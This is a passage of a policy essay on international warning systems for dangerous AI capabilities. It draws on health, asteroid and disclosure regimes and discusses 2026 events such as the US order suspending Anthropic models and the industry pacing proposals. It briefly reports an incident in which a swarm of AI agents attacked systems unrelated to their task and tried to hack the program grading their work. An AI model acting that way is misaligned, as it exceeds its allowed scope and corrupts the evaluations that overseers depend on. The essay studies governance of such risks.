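The International Health Regulations handle uncertainty better. Under older rules, states had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS began spreading in China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. In 2005 states agreed on broader rules, under which a government asks four questions about any unusual health event. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment.

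The middle column adapts the questions to AI, and the last one applies them to the weaknesses in current encryption.

| Health question | Possible AI version | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Could the capability cause serious harm? | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is the capability new, or earlier than experts expected? | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could it harm people abroad, or could foreign developers soon reproduce it? | Yes |
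| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Do other countries need to change their defenses? | Yes |

Under such a rule, the United States would have had to notify an international body within a day of assessing the findings, which would probably have been weeks or months before December. States could apply the questions without agreeing on a test score, a large advantage because evaluators can't yet measure danger well. But requiring any two positive answers would cover too many cases. A harmless new feature of a popular chatbot could count as both unexpected and international. Requiring a yes to the question about serious harm and to one other question would filter out most such cases.

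A government can delay the 24-hour deadline by delaying its assessment. The regulations partly address this by letting the WHO act on unofficial reports. The WHO can ask a government to verify a rumor, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other states. An AI body would need a similar power to follow up reports from employees, outside evaluators or foreign agencies.

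### What happened with COVID-19 and Omicron

COVID-19 tested these rules. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's China office learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a public bulletin on the Wuhan health commission's website. The office asked Chinese officials for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. A research team in Shanghai released the virus's genome on 11 January, a day before the government shared it. The Associated Press later reported that government laboratories had decoded it about a week earlier.

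The rules helped less than their drafters had hoped, but under them the WHO had people whose job was to notice a local bulletin, and a procedure for asking about it the next day. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, recommended letting the WHO publish outbreak information without a government's approval. That is good advice for AI too, at least for publishing the bare fact that a serious question remains unanswered.

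Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. In November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus soon after its scientists identified it, and within days many countries had banned travelers from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing their country for good science. A country that expects foreign governments to ban its AI products as soon as it reports a problem will hesitate to report one. States could agree that for a short period after a notice, perhaps two weeks, the notice alone does not justify a ban unless the developer refuses to answer questions.

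### Finders, coordinators and defenders

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker fixes it, and then one of them publishes the details. A dangerous AI capability is harder to handle this way because the developer often can't fix the systems at risk. If a model can find flaws in hospital equipment, the equipment's makers have to fix them, and they may not know the model exists.

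In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, with three roles. A finder discovers a capability and reports it to a coordinator. The coordinator judges its severity and passes the report to defenders, the agencies or companies that can reduce the harm.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* extends this model to AI systems that companies use internally, often before releasing them. Finders include a company's own evaluators, hired testers, independent researchers and government partners. They would report abilities with both civilian and harmful uses, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in a model's goals. Separate groups of defenders, each with a response plan ready, would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and stolen or sabotaged models. Company employees could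 take part but would have to step aside in some cases.

A report would describe where the company uses the model, what evidence there is for the capability and how secure the model is. It would also include three scores, one of which measures testing in expert hours, weighted by the testers' independence and access. For equally independent testers, 100 hours with full access to the model count as much as 500 hours of typing questions into it from outside. The paper stresses that these weights are only illustrative, but a foreign government could use such a score to judge how much effort had gone into testing.

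Another score estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do, and the coordinator would use it to help set priorities:

score = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

The score multiplies a model's compute by its autonomy and reach, each rated from 0 to 1. An unreleased model with 10²⁷ units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.01 would score 8 × 10²⁴. A weaker public model with 2 × 10²⁶ units, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.9 would score 9 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. The formula makes sense for a model that might misbehave, but it would have been misleading for the encryption findings, which came from unreleased models and were dangerous because of the knowledge itself. The paper proposes a minimum reach for very capable models and lets the coordinator consider other evidence, so a careful coordinator could still catch such a case. A separate rating for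 knowledge that could leak would be safer.

Much of what happened in 2026 resembled this model. Anthropic and OpenAI were the finders, the NSA acted as coordinator, and Cloudflare was among the defenders. The paper would give the coordinator's role to two parts of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security for legal intake and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for technical work. Neither agency can require reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot. A civilian coordinator would be easier for other states to trust, though it would still need help from the NSA's experts.

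The proposal gives less detail about warning defenders in other countries. It suggests that each major jurisdiction have its own coordinator, with a shared reporting format and agreements to recognize one another's work, but it sets no deadline for one coordinator to warn another. Without a deadline, a hospital in Kenya might wait months to hear about a flaw that American hospitals had already fixed.

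### What an AI notice could contain

IAWN's checklist can serve as a starting point for an AI notice. Almost everything in an asteroid notice is public, but an AI notice would need separate versions for the public, all governments, and a small group of technical experts. No government has proposed this template.

| Field | Asteroid equivalent | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number, date, and relation to earlier notices | Name of the asteroid | Public |
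| Broad type of capability | Description of the risk | Public |
| Developer and model | Discoverer | All governments; the public once the model is available |
| Systems or people at risk | Risk corridor | All governments, and the operators of those systems |
| Number of independent assessments, and any disagreement | Impact probability | Public |
| Estimated time before others have the capability | Impact date | All governments, as a range |
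| Who can use the model, and whether anyone has stolen it | Predicted path | All governments |
| Test methods, prompts and full results | Observations | Technical experts only |
| Protective steps | None in IAWN's checklist | Public |
| Date of the next update, and conditions for an all-clear | Planned observations | Public |

For example, suppose that a developer finds that its unreleased model can discover serious flaws in a common type of hospital software. The public version might contain this:

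- Type: cyberattack, unrelated to any earlier notice
- Checks: two of three independent teams confirmed the finding, and the third is still testing
- Action: hospitals should install security updates within 14 days of release
- Next update: 1 March, or sooner if someone uses the flaws in an attack

Governments would also learn the software's name, and that other developers might gain the same capability in two to five months. Only the software's makers and the technical experts would see the flaws themselves.

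A notice to 193 governments will eventually leak, and some of those governments may want to use the capability. The coordinator should therefore send them nothing that would help an attacker much if it were published. Naming the affected software is a close call. Defenders need the name, but attackers could also use it to work out where to look, so the coordinator might give the software's makers a short head start. The date of discovery should usually stay with the experts, since rivals could use it to work out how quickly a model got its result.

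Secrecy makes a notice harder to verify. Experts from several countries, including at least one without a frontier developer, could examine the evidence at the company's offices and publish only whether they agree with the finding. Governments that distrust one another might reject even this, but they would have more evidence to judge by than they did on 2 December 2026, when the NSA asked readers to trust an assessment whose basis it could not show them.

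The confidentiality should also expire. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only about 90 days behind American ones. This suggests that a long silence protects less than it seems to, although a general lag doesn't show how soon a Chinese laboratory would find the same weaknesses. The coordinator could have 90 days to tell all governments that a danger exists and what they should do, with an extension only if outside experts agree. The technical details could stay secret for as long as vulnerable systems remain in use. The United States would have a selfish reason to accept such a rule, because it would want to be told if the next dangerous capability appeared first in a Chinese laboratory.

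## What could states do after an AI warning, and who would decide?

States could ask a developer to hold a model back, cut off access to it, help defenders repair the systems at risk, or try to slow AI development together. Developers control most of these steps today, and nobody can order a coordinated slowdown. The US government did force two models offline in June 2026, but it had no published plan for doing so. States would probably have months to act, compared with almost eight years for asteroid 2024 YR4.

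### What each response needs

| Response | What it needs | Who can order it today |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model from the public | A developer willing to delay sales | The developer; the US government can ask |
| Protect the weights from theft | Very strong security, with government help against the best state hackers | The developer |
| Cut off access after release | Control of the servers that run the model | The developer; the US Commerce Department, through export controls; the European Commission, within the EU market |
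| Give defenders early use | A list of trusted organizations | The developer |
| Repair the systems at risk | Knowledge of the flaws and staff to fix them | Each system's maker and operator |
| Halt a training run | Someone able to confirm that it has stopped | The developer; no government is known to have ordered one |
| Slow development everywhere | Agreement between rival companies and states, and a way to check it | Nobody |

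Developers and governments tried several of these options in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and set up a program, Glasswing, that let selected organizations use it for defense. By May the model had found thousands of flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised Anthropic's restraint but warned policymakers not to assume that the next developer would do the same.

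In June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the government had approved. An executive order that month set up voluntary federal reviews before release that can last up to 30 days, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Withholding a model works only if nobody steals it. A report by the research organization RAND, cited in Anthropic (2026), describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND called that level "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

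Some responses also work against each other. Cutting off a model that finds software flaws, as a government did in June, takes it away from the people repairing those flaws as well as from attackers.

### How the US government switched off two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had unveiled days earlier. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the only way to comply in time was to disable both models for everyone.

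Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the order gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new frontier releases. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but outsiders could not check the government's case because the government never published the order.

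Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for certain exports. The department had often used such letters for chips bound for China, but never this broadly.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Under the terms given by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as quoted by the think tank AEI, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The public regained access to Fable 5, but only US organizations approved by the government regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said little about what had changed technically, so it is hard to tell whether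 the order made anyone safer.

The order may have made some people less safe. Many allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost access along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that, a week earlier, the president had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which American forces depend. Hendrix reports that a group of cybersecurity leaders organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, urged the government to reverse the order.

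The episode shows that a government with legal power over a developer can act much faster than space agencies could. SMPAG has no power to act on the thresholds it has published. The Commerce Department could act, but it had no published threshold for doing so. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who may switch off a model and on what evidence. The episode also shows that a plan would have to settle these questions. The plan should also list the defenders who would keep their access and the conditions for ending the order.

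Most states lack even that power. Brazil could ban an American model at home, but it could not stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model against Brazilian banks.

### How much time would states have?

Governments received the 2024 YR4 warning about 95 months before the possible impact. AI has no impact date, but one rough measure of lead time is how long downloadable models take to match the best closed ones. Until they match, a government can still limit a dangerous ability by dealing with a few companies. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the overall lag at about three months in December. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

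SMPAG decided to wait about three months for better data on the asteroid 2024 YR4. After an AI warning, a wait that long would use up a much larger share of the time available to respond.

| Hazard | Lead time | Share used by a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | About 95 months | 3% |
| AI cybersecurity abilities | 6–7 months | 43–50% |
| AI abilities overall | About 3 months | 100% |

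The June order alone lasted about a fifth of the three-month lag, and a full 30-day review would take a third of it.

These lags are averages across many tests, so a particular ability could spread faster or slower. People at Anthropic have forecast somewhat longer times. Logan Graham, who leads its safety testing, said in the spring that rival companies would match Mythos's abilities within six to 18 months. In September Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

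States have more time to prepare if they learn about a dangerous ability before the developer releases the model. Suppose a developer finds on 1 January that its model has a dangerous cyber ability and releases the model on 1 March, and an open-weight model matches it six months later, on 1 September. A government that hears on 1 January has eight months to prepare, while one that hears at the release has six. If the developer delays the release until May, defenders may gain two more months, although rivals may keep progressing.

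Lead time for AI depends partly on what people decide, whereas an asteroid's arrival date stays the same unless a mission changes its orbit. Better security, limits on chip exports or a developer's decision not to publish a model's weights could each lengthen the lead time, but a theft of the weights could end it overnight.

### What an open-weight release ends

Metreweli, the head of MI6, called the release of a model "a one-way door". Lin explains that if researchers find a dangerous ability after the developer has published the weights, a corrected version does not change the copies that people already run themselves.

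The release permanently rules out several responses in the table. The developer can no longer block a user, watch for misuse, add safeguards to existing copies or give defenders a head start. Alibaba reported more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months of 2026. Many were surely repeat downloads, but if each were a separate copy and Alibaba could delete 99.9 percent of them, 3 million would remain.

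States could still repair the systems at risk, prosecute attackers and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model. These measures reduce the harm but do not remove the ability to cause it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, compares open releases with exports of AI chips because policymakers may be unable to correct a mistake in either case.

States would therefore have to decide before the release date, since a warning that arrives afterward is much less useful. They could require developers who intend to publish a model's weights to report earlier, and at a lower level of ability. If a delay proved unnecessary, the developer would lose some weeks, but published weights could not be recalled.

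The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues against relying on restrictions because limited access concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies, and because the effort to keep bad actors out leaves too little money for strengthening the systems they would attack. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks. If open-weight models will have the same abilities within about six months, repairing vulnerable systems is the only lasting protection, and restrictions mainly give defenders time to do it.

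This argument is less persuasive for biology, because nobody can patch the human body as they can software. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. For that kind of ability, preventing the release may be the only response that works well.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Pausing AI development alone can put a company behind its rivals, whereas a deflection mission costs its sponsors money but doesn't set them back against competitors. A company with a three-month lead that paused alone for four months would end up a month behind its rival, but it would keep its lead if both paused for the same period.

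Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. Since 2023 the policy had tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards and implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it could not put the safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that promise. An executive said, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

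Anthropic's announcement gives three further reasons:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- The US government had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- One company might find the safeguards for more capable models impossible to build alone.

The company kept its existing protections. It also promised regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals, which it described as nonbinding.

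Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some concluded all AI companies' safety promises are worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that the revised policy makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report in which the company admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction.

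Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favorably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The old promise also had an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund prefer honesty about such limits to a promise the company would not keep, though they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the problem really requires collective action.

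They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. For the same reason, if a measurement in a warning system automatically triggers an expensive response, the people who would pay for the response should not make the measurement.

### The September proposal to slow down

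Seven months later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must use that option.

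Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a recent incident had shown what misaligned agents could do. In that incident, which involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading its work. Nobody was hurt, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could cause a catastrophe.

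Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of development, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most, because without them no rival could tell whether a company had slowed down. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. He had opposed such a delay in 2023, when he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

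*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their governments were less interested, and *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts did not expect the two presidents to agree to one when they met later that month. The White House did take steps toward an incident hotline with China, a much smaller commitment than a slowdown.

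Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the possible international agreements that Amodei listed, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models for dangerous abilities before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. Limit how fast AI may improve itself.
4. Slow all frontier development substantially, or pause it.

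Amodei compared the third option to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because governments could count missile silos from satellites but cannot see training methods or new algorithms that way.

Critics doubted the motives and the plan. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused the American companies of protecting their market dominance while they continued to expand their computing power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies from one country write the rules under an antitrust exemption. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the necessary cooperation between states was "highly unrealistic". She suggested holding companies responsible for the risks they create and limiting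 data centers' access to power and water, which governments could do without waiting for their rivals.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as a first voluntary step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

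Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He supposed, optimistically, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. If every wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the total delays would be:

- Anthropic's voluntary wait: 6 × 14 = 84 days
- Amodei's proposed law: 6 × 60 = 360 days to 6 × 90 = 540 days

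The law could therefore come close to the year or two that Amodei wants, but the voluntary wait would provide less than three months. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The companies' conduct in 2026 suggests that they will accept short delays on their own, but longer ones only if their rivals do too. A warning might persuade them that the danger is real, but they would still fear falling behind.

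### An advisory body that prepares options

An international AI warning system could use SMPAG's division of labor, in which specialists prepare options and governments choose among them. States would not have to give up any authority, so the United States and China could both join. This separation would also help with the problem that Anthropic described, because developers would have less reason to dispute an assessment that commits nobody to a pause.

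After a warning about a model that can attack hospital software, for example, the body might offer governments three options:

- Give the software's makers access to the model for 30 days before anyone else.
- Release the model with its cyber abilities blocked, and check the safeguards every week.
- Delay the release until hospitals have installed the repairs.

Each option would come with its likely cost, the organizations that must agree and the last date on which it would still work. The date matters most, because a planned open-weight release could remove all three options at once.

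SMPAG's membership is a poorer model. Space agencies have no commercial stake in an asteroid, whereas the equivalent AI body would consist of developers and security agencies, which have a stake in the result. It would also need software makers, hospitals, power companies, developers of open-weight models, and some members from countries without a frontier developer. Companies should supply facts and assess whether the options are practical, but they should not vote on recommendations about their own products.

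The body would also have to work much faster than SMPAG did over 2024 YR4. It should give governments its first list of options within about a week, even if the evidence is incomplete.

### The Scenario Response Registry

Specialists could meet that deadline more easily if they already knew what everyone intended to do. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for this purpose, run by a public authority. It would work in four steps:

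1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans and points out gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
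4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

Suppose a hospital network plans to disconnect vulnerable equipment within 24 hours of a warning and can manage without it for two days. The software's maker plans to deliver a repair within ten days. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the hospitals without their equipment for more than a week. The registry would show this problem before an emergency, while the maker still had time to hire more engineers.

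The plans would have a standard format and a date. Dates are useful because companies often revise their policies. Anthropic says it issued three more versions of its safety policy within about three months of the February change. The scenarios could be widely available, but Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the plans, since an attacker could learn a great deal from them.

Mengesha thinks sharing plans could improve coordination a good deal even if the plans were not legally binding. He would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

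The bond would have to be larger than the cost of the promised delay. If the delay would cost a company $200 million and the bond is $50 million, the company saves $150 million by breaking its promise. But a larger bond would also give the company a stronger reason to deny that the trigger had been met, the same problem that Anthropic had with its thresholds. An independent evaluator should therefore decide whether a trigger has been met.

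A single national authority would also miss much of the danger. Chinese and American developers are unlikely to file confidential plans with each other's governments. Each country could keep its own registry and share only the parts that others need, such as whom to call, how soon a developer would answer, and whether it would delay an open-weight release on request.

### What AI emergency exercises have covered

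A few groups have rehearsed parts of an AI emergency. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two tabletop exercises with companies and other agencies on AI security incidents. In January 2025 it used the results to publish a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. The playbook covers how to report an attack but not who could stop a company from releasing a model.

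*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and AI companies. The organizers observed that races between the players were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The sessions were not controlled experiments, and the players had no real money or military power at stake.

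The June 2026 order tested much more, although it wasn't planned as an exercise. It showed that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, that allies depended on the model for defense, and that the government had no public criteria for restoring access. A one-day rehearsal could have exposed all three problems without cutting off anyone's access.

Future exercises should include the people who would make the decisions, because technical staff tend to assume that someone will approve their plan. In one scenario, a developer could be planning to publish a model's weights in three weeks, while two of three evaluators believe the model could help novices make a biological weapon. Players would have to decide who asks for a delay, what to do if the developer refuses, and what to tell a rival government that has a similar model. Because new models appear every few months,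 officials should probably test their contact lists quarterly and run a full exercise every year.

### Should warnings wait for an agreed response?

One objection to an international warning system is that governments would receive alarms they could not act on. After a few such alarms, officials might stop paying attention, or treat sending a notice as a substitute for reducing the danger. Mengesha warns that without advance coordination, people may not have the critical conversations until the crisis is under way. Williams and Freund raise a similar concern about risk reports, since a company can announce a serious danger and carry on as before.

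Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want states to first build the means to respond. They call this an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development on demand. Controls on specialized chips would be a main tool. They favor eventually using the Off Switch for a global halt that might last decades, but they argue that even people who reject a halt should want the ability to impose one, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

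Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise separates preparing to slow down from deciding to do so. Before the Hugging Face incident, he thought it premature to force companies to slow down, partly because the available tools were poor, but he still wanted people to prepare. The distinction is useful, but a power is easier to misuse once it exists. The June order shows how a government could use such a power on thin or secret evidence, so any off switch would need published criteria and quick review by someone outside the agency that uses it.

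The case for starting with shared assessment is that states will not accept burdensome measures against a danger they do not believe in. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty about biological risks made it hard to persuade others to act. A joint finding by American, Chinese and other experts would be harder to dismiss as one company's marketing or one government's attempt to hold back a rival. States also agreed on asteroid warnings without agreeing on who would order a deflection. The warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 was still useful because observers and governments learned from it what to watch.

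Many responses to an AI warning need no international agreement. A hospital can install a software fix, a cloud company can look for suspicious customers, and a government can give its own defenders access to a model. An early warning helps all of them, even if the United States and China never agree to slow AI development.

States should therefore start issuing warnings before they agree on the hardest responses, but they can't put off planning those responses as they did for asteroids. Eight years' notice of an asteroid would have let them argue about a mission for several months and still launch one, but with three to seven months' notice of an AI danger, they could run out of time while still arguing. Every warning should at least trigger a meeting within days, a list of options with deadlines, and a public date by which each government will announce its decision.
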